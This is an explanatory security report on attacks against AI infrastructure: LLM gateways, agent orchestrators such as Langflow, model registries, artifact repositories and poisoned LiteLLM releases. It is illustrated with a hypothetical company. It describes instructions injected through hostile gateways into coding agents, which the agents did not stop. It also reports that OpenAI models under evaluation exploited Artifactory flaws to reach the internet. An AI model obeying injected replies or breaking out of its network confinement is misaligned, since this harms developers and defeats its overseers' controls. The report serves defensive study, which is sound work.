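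In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode by using a gateway they controlled to insert 400 harmful instructions. Without added protection, none of the four agents stopped any of the kinds of alteration the researchers tried. Lists of permitted commands and review by another model reduced the danger but did not remove it. The experiment did not measure how often gateways become hostile.

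Some evidence on frequency comes from gateways run by third parties. Many developers buy cheap model access from resellers or use free relays run by strangers, which do the same job as Pellworth's gateway. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free services. Nine inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen used cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from an account whose key the researchers had exposed to it.

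Nine out of 428 is about 2%, which is a lot for something that can take over a developer's computer. But the figure covers services from online marketplaces and public lists, so it shouldn't be applied to gateways that companies run themselves. Researchers have shown only in a test that those gateways can alter replies.

Liu and colleagues also set up poorly secured decoys and recorded the traffic that strangers sent through them. They saw 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex, which contained 99 credentials, and 401 sessions already running in a mode that lets the agent act without asking. Anyone who controlled a real server in that position could have sent those agents commands.

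Software that looks for suspicious replies flagged 89% of plain insertions and about half of those designed to avoid notice, according to Crosley's account of the same study. A more thorough remedy would be for model companies to sign their replies, so an agent could check that nobody had changed them on the way. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that did.

An inference server produces the replies itself, so an attacker who controls one has the same power over the agents that use it. The attacker may not need to break in, because Ollama's functions for managing models have no login either, and anyone who can reach them may be able to delete a model or replace it with a different one under the same name.

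### One store of keys or many copies

According to Expert Insights, Wiz argues that organisations should stop treating gateways as developer tooling and protect them as top-tier security assets. Some would go further and say a gateway makes a company less secure, because it gathers secrets that used to be kept separately. Before Pellworth had a gateway, an intruder in the visit-summary application would have got that application's keys and prompts but nothing from the other three applications.

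Before the gateway, each of the four applications needed its own access to the model companies, so copies of the provider keys sat in settings files, on laptops and on the build server. The keys could have leaked from any of them. With the gateway, each application has only a limited virtual key, which an administrator can block in one step while everything else keeps working.

Which arrangement is safer depends partly on how likely each part is to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four applications has a 5% chance of leaking its keys each year, independently of the others, and that all four use the same three provider keys. The chance that at least one leaks is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The provider keys would be safer in a gateway only if its yearly chance of a break-in were lower than that. For an unpatched gateway on a public address with the example master key, the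 chance is well above 19%.

The comparison also changes if each application has its own key. Some model providers let a customer create separate keys, each with its own spending limit. A leak then exposes one limited key, much as it would with a gateway. The gateway still adds a single place to set limits and see usage across all providers.

Those limits exist only if someone sets them. LiteLLM lets an administrator cap the budget and lifetime of every new key, or write a rule that all keys must meet. The gateway applies an older form of that rule when a user creates a key but not when the user edits it. If the rule requires keys to expire within a week, a developer could create a key that does and then remove the expiry date.

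The limits on virtual keys also work only if the gateway enforces them, so the flaws that turned ordinary users into administrators seriously weaken the case for gateways. On a version with those flaws, an attacker could use a leaked virtual key with a ten-dollar budget to obtain every provider key on the server.

The gateway logs which key was used for each request, which is more than most companies would know about four separate applications. But only paying LiteLLM customers get a log of administrators' actions, automatic key replacement and the use of an external secret store. A company on the free version may see that someone used a key but not who created it. An intruder who controls the gateway could also change the logs or switch them off.

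Pellworth can revoke virtual keys quickly, but if an attacker compromises the gateway itself, it has to replace its provider keys at three model companies, along with the database password and the tokens for its tools. The gateway held all of these, so Pellworth at least has a complete list of what to replace.

The defence of gateways is weakest on altered replies, because a gateway sits between the coding agents and the model company and could alter replies even if it stored no keys. Pellworth could avoid this risk by letting its agents connect directly to the model company, but each developer's machine would then need its own credential, and the keys would be scattered again.

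Someone also has to revoke a leaked key. In May 2026, LiteLLM's maker accidentally published a file containing the master key of an internal tool that it used to run AI agents. The company noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The key still worked in October, when an attacker used it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces three stolen GitHub tokens and a malicious version of LiteLLM to that key.

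## Agent orchestrators: servers built to run code

A gateway only needs to forward requests, so if an outsider can run commands on Pellworth's, something has gone wrong. An orchestrator, however, exists to run code that people send it. When a colleague adds a few lines of Python to the support agent to tidy up clinic names, Langflow has to run them, and it would run a stranger's lines the same way. An attacker only needs to be accepted as someone who may submit code, and doesn't have to disguise the code itself.

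### The check, the isolation and the permissions

A login usually controls who may submit code, sometimes along with a rule about roles. The code can run inside the server's own process, or it can be isolated in a separate container or virtual machine that cannot read the server's files and memory. Permissions determine what the code can reach from there, such as files, internal networks and cloud storage.

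Suppose an attacker gets past the login on Pellworth's orchestrator, which runs on a cloud machine with permission to read the clinics' uploaded documents. Without isolation, the attacker's code can take the mailbox password from the server and use the machine's cloud permission to copy the documents. Removing that permission would protect the documents, but the attacker could still take the mailbox password. If the code ran in a sealed container with no credentials, the attacker would gain little beyond computing time.

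Isolation can't remove every risk, because Pellworth must still give the workflow the mailbox credential that the support agent needs to do its job.

Langflow relies heavily on the check because users' code runs inside the server process. Field Effect's *Langflow vulnerability chain under active exploitation* (2026) explains that submitted code runs with the permissions of Langflow's service account, the account the operator uses to run the program. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reports that one flaw could let code run as root, the account with full control of a Linux system.

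### How many Langflow flaws attackers have used

Before 2026, there was evidence of attacks on only one Langflow flaw. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, count eleven more by August 2026 in *Same Target, Different Playbooks*. Soon afterwards, SecurityWeek reported attacks on a thirteenth, CVE-2026-0768.

CISA's shorter KEV catalog contained six Langflow flaws on 27 August, according to CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), and VulnCheck's list also has six. Secondary reports disagree largely because they rely on different lists. In June, The Stack called CVE-2026-5027 the third Langflow flaw exploited that year, but VulnCheck had already recorded attacks on four others. VulnCheck also listed CVE-2025-34291 four months before CISA did.

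The table shows CISA's six entries and two exploited flaws that were missing from its catalog at the end of August.

| Flaw | What went wrong | What the attacker needed | Added to the KEV catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | A function for checking code ran it without a login | A connection | 5 May 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | A public workflow accepted a visitor's code | A connection and a public workflow | 25 March 2026 |
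| CVE-2025-34291 | Other websites could act through a user's browser | A user who opened a malicious page | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | Users could run one another's workflows | A login | 7 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | The server ran an outsider's code | A connection | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Default installations treated any caller as an administrator | A connection | 4 August 2026 |
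| CVE-2026-5027 | An uploaded file could land anywhere on the server | A login, which default settings supplied | Not by 27 August |
| CVE-2026-33497 | A function for pictures returned other files | A connection | Not by 27 August |

Attacks continued in the autumn. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported attempts to exploit a critical flaw in October. On 28 October IBM, which owns Langflow, disclosed two more flaws that attackers can exploit without an account. Both affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) says the only remedy IBM offered was updating to 1.13.0.

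### The function that checks code

People can write their own components in Langflow's editor. Langflow checks that the code is valid by loading it, which can run some of the code because Python executes parts of a function's definition as it loads.

Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could connect to a Langflow server could use this function without logging in. CISA catalogued the flaw, CVE-2025-3248, as a missing login, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). In June 2025, the security company Trend Micro reported that attackers were using the flaw to install Flodrix. This malware adds the server to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that its operators can use to flood other sites with traffic.

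The flaw was still useful to attackers long after the fix. Social media posts from November 2026, collected on the same Intruder page, describe an attack on a VulnCheck decoy from an address Microsoft had linked to a campaign run with AI agents. The attacker wanted keys for AI services.

Version 1.3.0 required a login to use the function, but the function still ran the code it checked. Several later attacks bypassed the login.

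Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026011247* (2026) places CVE-2026-0768 in the same function. Researchers reported it in July 2025 and published it in January 2026, when Cybersecurity Help's bulletin listed no fix. An attacker needed no credentials, probably because Langflow's automatic login mode supplied them. SecurityWeek gives 1.4.2 as the last affected version, but later versions may not be safe. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-9198 Detail*, the function still ran submitted code in version 1.10.0.

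CVE-2025-34291 let attackers reach Langflow through an employee's browser. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's replies unless the second site permits it, and Langflow permitted every site. It also set its login cookie so that browsers would attach it to requests started by other sites. If a logged-in Pellworth developer opened a malicious page, the page could obtain the developer's access and use it to submit code to the checking function.

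Obsidian Security, which also found the three LiteLLM flaws, described this attack in December 2025. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it could give an attacker full control of the system. MuddyWater, a hacking group linked to the Iranian government, has reportedly used it. Each part would have been less serious alone. The cookie and browser settings let a stranger get a user's login, and the checking function let the stranger use that login to take control of the server.

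CVE-2026-9198 was simpler. In versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, a default installation gave an administrator token to anyone who asked, and the holder could then use the checking function. Field Effect notes that each half of the attack also has its own CVE, which is another reason counts differ. Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, says in its alert *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) that the attack gave full remote code execution on default deployments.

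CVE-2026-0770 also let an outsider run code without a login, according to SIRP's *CVE-2026-0770 on CISA KEV*. VulnCheck had evidence of attacks in February, five months before CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog.

### Functions that strangers are supposed to use

Langflow lets an operator share a workflow with people who have no account. Pellworth might put an appointment assistant on a public page where visitors can ask it questions. The function behind that page has to work without a login, so it is safe only if visitors can control the question and nothing else.

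CVE-2026-33017 let a caller without a login choose the code that Langflow ran. Wazuh, a maker of open-source security software, explains that the caller could replace the stored definition of a public workflow with one containing Python code. Langflow then ran that code with its own privileges and, according to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*, without isolation. Attackers began using the flaw within a day of the advisory, some of them to mine cryptocurrency.

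In August, five months later, IBM disclosed a similar problem in a newer public function. The function uses Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a standard that lets agents call one another across different systems. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-19286, which let an outsider run code on the server if the operator had turned on A2A and published an agent that required no login.

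CVE-2026-33497 came from Langflow's login page, which shows users' profile pictures. The function that supplies the pictures must therefore work before anyone has logged in. It didn't check that the requested file was in the pictures folder, so an outsider could read any file that Langflow could open, including the one holding the key it uses to sign login tokens. With that key, an attacker could make a valid administrator token.

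Langflow fixed the function in version 1.7.1, but a signing key copied before the update still works, so CrowdSec advises operators to replace the key after updating. CrowdSec saw attempts at the attack from 275 internet addresses in late August and cannot confirm that any succeeded. Most of the sources it traced were in a single Amazon cloud region, so there may have been few attackers.

### Uploads and other people's workflows

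CVE-2026-5027 was a flaw in Langflow's file uploads, not in its handling of code. The server used an uploaded file's name to decide where to save it, without checking that the resulting path stayed inside the upload folder. An attacker could write a file anywhere Langflow had permission to write. If the server or its operating system later ran that file, the attacker had remote code execution.

The security company Tenable reported the flaw in January 2026, and the maintainers fixed it in version 1.9.0, which CrowdSec dates to 14 April. The Stack says they took six months to acknowledge and fix it, which looks too long given those dates. The official record, MITRE's *Langflow* (2026), appeared on 27 March. If these dates are right, the flaw was public for 18 days before the fixed release.

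To see how attackers use such flaws, Reiter and colleagues set up real, vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys. One intruder entered through the upload flaw on 20 May, installed remote-access software and ran a program that collected credentials. On another decoy, an intruder got in through CVE-2025-3248, mined cryptocurrency, switched off the audit log and later exploited a second code-execution flaw, CVE-2026-0769. That intruder also scanned for new targets.

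Isolation and narrow permissions would have hindered the first intruder more than the second. A container without credentials would have left the first almost nothing to steal, but the second mainly wanted processor time, which any working container has to provide.

CVE-2026-55255 let a logged-in user run someone else's workflow by giving its identifier, according to Qualys' *CISA Warns About Langflow Authorization Bypass Vulnerability Exploitation (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026). Exploiting it required no code. NIST's *CVE-2026-55255* shows fixes in Langflow's 1.9 series.

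At Pellworth, a trainee with a Langflow account could have run the support agent, which can read the mailbox and look up customers. How much of that data the trainee could see would have depended on what the agent returns. Isolating the agent's code wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent would have been doing its normal work for someone who shouldn't have been able to run it.

### n8n, Flowise and Ray

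Other orchestrators have had critical flaws in different parts of their software. In January 2026, n8n disclosed CVE-2026-21858, which has the maximum severity score of 10 and which Techzine says allowed a complete takeover. The security company Cyera found that n8n's web form handling did not properly check what kind of request it received. On a server with a public form, an outsider could use this to read n8n's own files, including the secrets needed to pose as an administrator.

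An n8n administrator can build a workflow that runs commands. The flaw itself only exposed files, but an attacker could combine it with the product's normal features to take control of the server. n8n fixed the flaw in version 1.121.0, before the details became public.

CVE-2025-59528 affected a Flowise component for connecting an agent to an MCP server. Users entered the connection details as text, and Flowise ran that text as JavaScript instead of only reading it. Version 3.0.6 fixed the flaw. A form for connection details looks harmless, so developers may not guard it as they would a code editor, which they expect to run code.

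Ray is a framework that spreads Python work across many machines, often to train or serve models. It is not mainly a tool for building agents, but like an agent orchestrator, it is built to run code, which it accepts through its job interface. That interface required no login. Ray's maker, Anyscale, says this is not a defect because Ray should run on a trusted network.

In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported ShadowRay, the first large campaign against exposed Ray servers. In November 2025 it reported a second, in which attackers used the same interface to mine cryptocurrency and made infected Ray servers attack others automatically. Ray 2.52, released that month, added an optional login and fixed CVE-2025-62593, which let a malicious web page reach Ray on a developer's computer, much as CVE-2025-34291 did with Langflow.

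CISA added Kestra, a general workflow orchestrator, to its KEV catalog in September 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

### A faulty design or a run of bugs

Langflow's thirteen exploited flaws suggest that its design is at fault. Langflow must run users' code, and it does so inside the server process. Many functions can run that code, so the developers have to get the security check right in every one. Some of these functions must accept requests from unauthenticated users. One missed check is enough for an attacker to take over the whole server, and fixing that check does not fix the others.

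Eight of the thirteen Langflow flaws ended with the server running code an attacker had submitted. The function that checks components was involved in at least four, even though the first fix had required a login to use it. Public workflows and public A2A agents had similar flaws within five months of each other.

Langflow's vulnerability count may partly reflect its popularity rather than its design, because popular software attracts more scrutiny and researchers who search harder find more flaws. Langflow has more than 150,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of interest among developers, and Radical Notion's *langflow-ai langflow Vulnerabilities* lists 107 published CVEs since 2024. Many of Langflow's flaws are also unrelated to running code. Any web application that accepts uploads or displays pictures can have the flaws behind CVE-2026-5027 and CVE-2026-33497.

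The sudden rise in exploited flaws is also partly due to increased monitoring. VulnCheck set up its Langflow decoys in 2026, after noticing that attackers might target the product. One of the flaws it added in August, CVE-2024-37014, was two years old. Its count of more than 15,000 successful attacks also comes from the decoys, so it doesn't measure how many companies suffered losses.

Even the figure of eight in thirteen needs care, because attackers prefer flaws that let them run code, and a list of exploited flaws will therefore contain a higher proportion of these than a list of all flaws. The repeated flaws found in one function are better evidence. Researchers would not have found more of them if the first fix had stopped the function from running code, even though they tend to look again where someone has already found a problem.

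Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, quoted by The Stack, blames fast-moving projects and slow security responses, but also "users who deploy first and secure never". Operators' habits help explain why attackers could reach so many servers, but they don't explain CVE-2026-9198, which worked on a default installation.

The design argument is most convincing as an explanation of how severe the flaws were. Scrutiny can account for the number of flaws people found, but not for why a mistake in one check so often exposed the entire server. If Langflow had made the same mistakes with proper isolation, it might have had just as many CVEs, but several would have done operators much less harm.

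Isolation would not fully solve the problem. LiteLLM tried to confine its guardrail code, and researchers got out. Narrower restrictions in Langflow have not always held either. In August, Security NEXT reported flaws including one that let a logged-in user bypass the setting that disables custom components. In October, IBM disclosed another flaw, in Langflow's built-in AI assistant. According to KIberblick, a user with few rights could get the assistant to write a component containing system commands and submit it.

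Langflow's newer default restricts component code to administrators, which should make an ordinary user's stolen login much less useful. But this only tightens the permission check, so an attacker who becomes an administrator, as CVE-2026-9198 allowed, would still control the server.

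## Artifact repositories and model registries: stores that other systems trust

Pellworth's artifact repository does three jobs, and each gives an attacker a different opportunity, even though the repository, unlike the orchestrator, isn't built to run users' code. It stores the company's packaged code, container images and models, so anyone who can read it can copy them, along with any passwords that developers left inside. It supplies files to builds and deployments, so anyone who can alter a file can get the altered version onto every machine that installs it. It also fetches packages from the internet for machines that have no internet connection, so a program on one of those machines may be able to reach the internet through it.

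### Reading the store

In August 2026, JFrog disclosed two Artifactory flaws that could let a stranger download any file from a repository. NetSPI, the security company that found them, says they affected every version of the open-source and Enterprise editions at the time. CVE-2026-42018 involved anonymous access, an optional setting that lets people use the repository without logging in. According to JFrog, Artifactory could give a stranger a token for its internal anonymous-visitor account even when the setting was off. CVE-2026-69107 let a visitor without a login get restricted files under certain conditions.

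Pellworth could lose passwords as well as code this way. Suppose a developer copied a settings file containing the database password into a container image, then removed the file from the next version. If the repository still has the old image, anyone who can download it can read the password, which works until someone changes it.

Build records can contain secrets too. CVE-2026-66018 let a user with permission to read builds see another repository's environment properties, the settings a build passes to the programs it runs. Several other flaws disclosed in August revealed only metadata about private packages. That is less serious, but a list of a company's internal package names would help an attacker publish lookalike packages on a public index.

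### Altering what the repository supplies

In cache poisoning, an attacker gets a caching proxy to save the wrong file under a trusted package's name. Every later build that requests that package from the proxy receives the attacker's file.

The best-explained case is CVE-2024-6915, a flaw in JFrog's Artifactory that the company fixed in August 2024. GitHub's *Attacks on Maven proxy repositories* describes how a researcher found it while studying the servers that companies use to store packages for Maven, a popular Java build tool. Artifactory and the public repository behind it could interpret the same web address differently. When they did, Artifactory requested one package, received another, and saved it under the first one's name.

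The attack worked only if the public repository interpreted addresses in a particular way. Maven Central and Python's main index did not, but the main repositories for Docker and npm, JavaScript's package system, did. The researcher demonstrated the attack on npm by swapping the descriptions of two harmless packages. The npm program on the developer's machine warned that the names didn't match but still installed the wrong package.

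According to GitHub, even checksums can fail here. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file does. If the attacker can also alter the checksum stored in the repository, the poisoned file will appear correct. A build that recorded the checksum before the attack could still detect the change, but one installing the package for the first time would have no earlier checksum to compare.

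AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 and includes it because Artifactory also supplies the packages, containers and models used in AI systems. In 2024, BeyondMachines' *JFrog Artifactory repository manager vulnerability allows cache poisoning attack* advised operators to turn off anonymous access or remove anonymous visitors' permission to add files to the cache. Operators can easily overlook that permission because, on a caching proxy, downloading a package may also cause the server to store a new file.

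On 12 August 2026, JFrog disclosed two more cache poisoning flaws. CVE-2026-69105 could let someone without a login get untrusted package content into the cache, and CVE-2026-69106 could let a user with few rights poison cached metadata. The security company Oligo had reported the second flaw in June, together with CVE-2026-65922, which let users write to restricted metadata. Infosecurity Magazine explains that both flaws Oligo reported let attackers change a package's metadata without changing the package itself. A scan that checked only the stored packages could therefore miss the tampering.

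### Model files that run code

Some model files can run code when a program loads them. Python's pickle format, a common way to save models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call Python functions. Whoever wrote the file can therefore run code on the machine that loads it, before anyone has used the model. The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only arrays of numbers and a description of them.

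This general weakness is called unsafe deserialization. Deserialization turns stored data back into objects that a program can use, and it is unsafe if the data can trigger actions of its own. Both the repository and the machines it supplies can be vulnerable. NCSC-NL, the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre, warns that a deserialization flaw in Artifactory's package handling, CVE-2026-65617, could let an attacker run code or manipulate data.

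A flaw disclosed in MLflow in 2026 shows how an attacker might gain the access needed to replace a model. Before version 3.11.0, an attacker could make MLflow's built-in model gateway send secrets from the server to an outside address, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4035*. These could include the keys to the cloud storage that holds the model files. The attacker needed no account on a default server without a login, and only an ordinary user's account if the operator had turned on MLflow's basic login.

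OffSeq lists poisoned files and code execution on other systems as possible results. At Pellworth, an attacker with the storage key could replace the model that flags urgent appointments. The production system would load the replacement the next time it fetched the version labelled "champion", even though nobody had moved the label. If Pellworth had saved the model with pickle, the attacker's code could run on the production server.

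Saving the model in safetensors would prevent the attacker's code from running, but the attacker could still substitute a model that marked emergencies as routine. Tampering with a registry's records can also mislead the people who check its models. CrowdSec warns of this in discussing CVE-2026-2652, which left some MLflow functions without a login check. It says MLflow's access controls have not kept pace as its functions have grown, and lists related flaws, including one that let outsiders read files and another that could let them run code if the operator had enabled certain jobs.

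### MLflow's webhook flaw

A webhook is a message that one program automatically sends to another when something happens. Pellworth could have MLflow notify the build server whenever someone registers a new model version. The person setting up the webhook chooses the address, and MLflow can send a test message and show the reply.

A server that sends messages to addresses chosen by its users is open to server-side request forgery (SSRF) unless it refuses internal addresses. Early versions of this feature in MLflow had no such check. *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that a logged-in attacker could make MLflow contact internal services in versions before 3.9.0. MLflow's developers added protection, in version 3.10.0 according to SecurityWeek, but attackers could bypass it through CVE-2026-64849.

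OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) describes two gaps in the new check. MLflow looked up the webhook's hostname and checked the resulting numerical address, then looked up the hostname again when it sent the message. The hostname's owner could change the address between lookups, so a name that led to an ordinary outside server during the check could lead to the metadata service when MLflow sent the message. MLflow also followed redirects, which are replies that send the caller to a different address, without checking the new address.

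The test function made both gaps much more serious because it returned the reply to whoever ran the test. If the metadata service replied with the machine's cloud credentials, the attacker could read them. To close the gaps, MLflow had to check the address it was actually about to contact, including after a redirect. Its developers fixed the flaw in version 3.15.0.

An attacker needed no login if the operator had left authentication off, but needed a valid account if MLflow's basic login was turned on. The original wording in the US government's NVD record, *CVE-2026-64849 Detail* (2026), called the function unauthenticated without mentioning this condition. The OpenCVE version, updated in November, adds the condition and limits the flaw to versions 3.3.0 and later.

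The correction matters less in practice than it might seem. MLflow's own advisory, which OSV's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) identifies as GHSA-7gwp-5pfp-969j, says that the default server offers the webhook functions without authentication, as SecurityWeek reports. An operator who ran MLflow with its default settings on a public address therefore left it open to attack by anyone. An operator who had turned on the login still needed the update, because a stolen password would be enough for an attack.

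The CVE appeared on 17 August 2026. The security company watchTowr said attacks on cloud-hosted servers began within hours of the CVE's assignment, according to SecurityWeek. Yordan Ganchev, a threat intelligence specialist at watchTowr, told Cyber Daily that the company's honeypots had recorded attempts to get credentials and secrets from well-known internal addresses. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on 19 August and gave federal agencies until 2 September to act.

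The honeypots show what the attackers wanted, but not how many real companies lost credentials. The damage would also depend on the permissions of the cloud machine running MLflow. If Pellworth's machine could read model files, a thief could copy them, and could also replace them if the machine had write access to the storage.

### The proxy as a way out

Some organisations put sensitive machines on a network with no internet connection. Builds on these machines still need public packages, so the organisation often lets them contact an artifact repository, which downloads packages for them. The firewall has to allow the repository's outgoing connections. Unless the operator restricts which destinations the repository can contact, an SSRF flaw in the repository may let a program on the isolated network send requests to the rest of the internet.

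In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to reach the internet, according to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026).

JFrog released Artifactory 7.161.15 on 27 July. Reports often refer to eight flaws. ToolsLib (2026) traces that count to BleepingComputer, which counted the CVEs in the release that were credited to OpenAI. JFrog lists thirteen Artifactory flaws published that day, nine of them fixed in 7.161.15. The one missing from the count of eight may be CVE-2026-65922, which Oligo had reported in June.

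| Class | Flaws | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| SSRF | CVE-2026-65923, CVE-2026-65924, CVE-2026-65925 | Make the repository contact unintended addresses and, with the last two, read the replies |
| Faulty identity or permission checks | CVE-2026-66014, CVE-2026-66015 | Gain more rights, including temporary administrator access with the second |
| Writing outside permitted areas | CVE-2026-65921, CVE-2026-65922 | Put files outside the intended folder or change restricted metadata |
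| Unsafe deserialization | CVE-2026-65617 | Read, change or disrupt data through package handling |
| Disclosure of secrets | CVE-2026-66018 | Read build settings from another repository |

JFrog rates five of the nine flaws high and four medium, and the medium group includes all three SSRF flaws. An operator who sorted pending updates by individual severity could have put them well down the list, although the combination was more dangerous than any single flaw.

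JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* says that an attacker could chain several of the flaws into a critical attack if anonymous access was on. The setting is off by default, and JFrog advises against using it in production. This condition fits NCSC-NL's severity data, in which each of the nine flaws requires the attacker to have at least some rights on the server. Anonymous access can give a stranger basic rights without an account.

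The flaws would still pose a risk with anonymous access turned off. Pellworth's developers and build server all have accounts on the repository, so an attacker who stole one of their credentials might have the rights needed to exploit a given flaw. On some older versions, the separate flaw CVE-2026-42018 could also give a stranger the anonymous account's token while the setting was off. JFrog does not say whether that token was enough for the full chain.

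JFrog also released fixes for several earlier branches, so operators of older versions did not have to move to 7.161.15. The July update was soon insufficient, however, because the next release, on 12 August, addressed 21 more CVEs, and another on 25 August addressed four.

### An administrator account for a stranger

On 28 August, JFrog fixed CVE-2026-82329, a critical flaw that could give anyone with network access to a self-hosted Artifactory server administrator rights on it. JFrog says the flaw affected the default configuration, so turning off anonymous access did not protect against it. JFrog's chief technology officer, Yoav Landman, said it was unrelated to the July chain, according to Forkast.

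Artifactory consists of several services that have to authenticate one another. The Stack reports that the fix and a public demonstration suggest an attacker could pose as one of these services and then create an administrator token. JFrog advised operators who couldn't update quickly to add another secret key, so that the server would accept only the operator's own keys when a service tried to register.

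Anyone with administrator access can misuse all three of the repository's functions. At Pellworth, the intruder could copy the stored code and models, replace a package that the build server uses, and change which outside sources the repository contacts. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 2 September, five days after the fix. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) also cites public reports that attackers were exploiting it.

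JFrog now restricts new self-hosted releases and their detailed notes to customers who log in. This may make it harder for attackers to find a flaw by comparing the old and new code, but it can also leave operators with less information when deciding how urgently to update. In its public notes for a release on 26 October, JFrog says it fixed several high-severity problems but withholds the details.

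### A repository that outsiders cannot reach

Even a repository that accepts no connections from outside fetches files that outsiders wrote, and the way it processes them may put the repository itself at risk.

GitHub points out that repository software often opens packages to read their descriptions, identify their dependencies, check for malware and display their contents. An attacker can publish a package that exploits a bug in one of these steps, then wait for a private repository to fetch it.

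The researcher found such mistakes in two products. Reposilite, an open-source repository for Java packages, could write files outside the intended folder when it unpacked a package's documentation, which could let an attacker run code on the server (CVE-2024-36116). In Reposilite and Sonatype Nexus 2, a package could also contain a script that ran in the browser of a logged-in user who viewed it. The script could act on the repository with that user's rights, even though the attacker had no connection to the server.

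Blocking connections from outside still prevents many attacks. An attacker has to send requests to the repository to exploit CVE-2024-6915 or CVE-2026-82329. If Pellworth's server is reachable only from inside the company's network, the attacker must first get into that network some other way, perhaps through a developer's laptop.

An attacker who relies on a malicious package also has to wait for someone at Pellworth to request it. This is a serious obstacle if the package is new and nobody uses it, but a much smaller one if the attacker can publish a new version of a package that Pellworth's builds already fetch automatically.

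It is more useful to ask separately who can connect to a server and whose files it processes than to broaden "exposed" to include any server that processes outsiders' files. The broader meaning would cover almost every mail server and office computer, so the word would no longer help an operator decide which servers to take off the public internet. Keeping outsiders from connecting to the repository may give Pellworth extra time to fix a flaw in the login check, but not a flaw in how the repository unpacks the packages it fetches.

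## Poisoned releases: compromise without an exposed server

Even if Pellworth blocked every incoming connection to its gateway, an attacker could still get in through a supply-chain compromise, by adding malicious code to an update. Pellworth's own machine requests the update, so a firewall that only blocks incoming connections won't stop the download.

An attacker who poisons a release doesn't have to find an exposed server or exploit a flaw or weak setting in it, and may not know who the victims are until the stolen passwords arrive. Updating quickly protects operators from known flaws, but it also makes them more likely to install a malicious release before anyone notices it.

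Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM twice in 2026, in March and in October. The second attack succeeded despite the changes LiteLLM had made after the first.

### March: a scanner that could read the publishing passwords

The March attack began with Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that checks software for known flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically in its release pipeline, which tests, builds and publishes each version. On 19 March, the criminal group TeamPCP used a Trivy service account to publish a malicious version of the scanner, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build system, so projects set to use an older version could also get the malicious code.

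Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, describe how this gave the attackers access to LiteLLM. LiteLLM's pipeline didn't specify a version of Trivy, so it fetched the malicious one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so Trivy could read them even though it didn't need them.

The attackers then bypassed the pipeline and uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, Python's main public package index, on 24 March at 10:39 UTC. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards. They didn't change the main branch of LiteLLM's public source code, so a developer who read that code before updating would have found nothing wrong.

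LiteLLM version 1.82.7 had malicious code in its gateway program. Version 1.82.8 also had a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the code could run even when no program was using LiteLLM. According to Dholakia and Jaffer, the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and SSH keys, which administrators use to log in to other machines. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) also lists command histories and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. The malware sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

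Blocking that address might not have been enough. Datadog Security Labs found that when malware from earlier in the same campaign couldn't reach the attackers' server, it used the victim's own GitHub token to create a repository for the stolen data. Most companies allow their build servers to contact GitHub, so they would have had trouble telling this from normal traffic.

Many victims may not have known that they used LiteLLM, because other packages install it as a dependency. The threat intelligence company SOCRadar lists MLflow, the agent framework CrewAI and the coding agent OpenHands among those packages. If a Pellworth developer had installed MLflow that morning, they could have installed the malicious LiteLLM with it.

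Operators who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, the ready-made container for running the gateway, were unaffected because its build file specified exact component versions and did not use the malicious PyPI packages. Operators who built a container during the attack and set it to install the newest LiteLLM were not protected in this way.

### How many organisations the March releases reached

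LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* puts the time at about three hours and says people download LiteLLM roughly 3.4 million times a day. If downloads were spread evenly over the day, there would be about 94,000 in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. Both figures overestimate the number of infected machines, partly because many of those downloads would have been of older versions.

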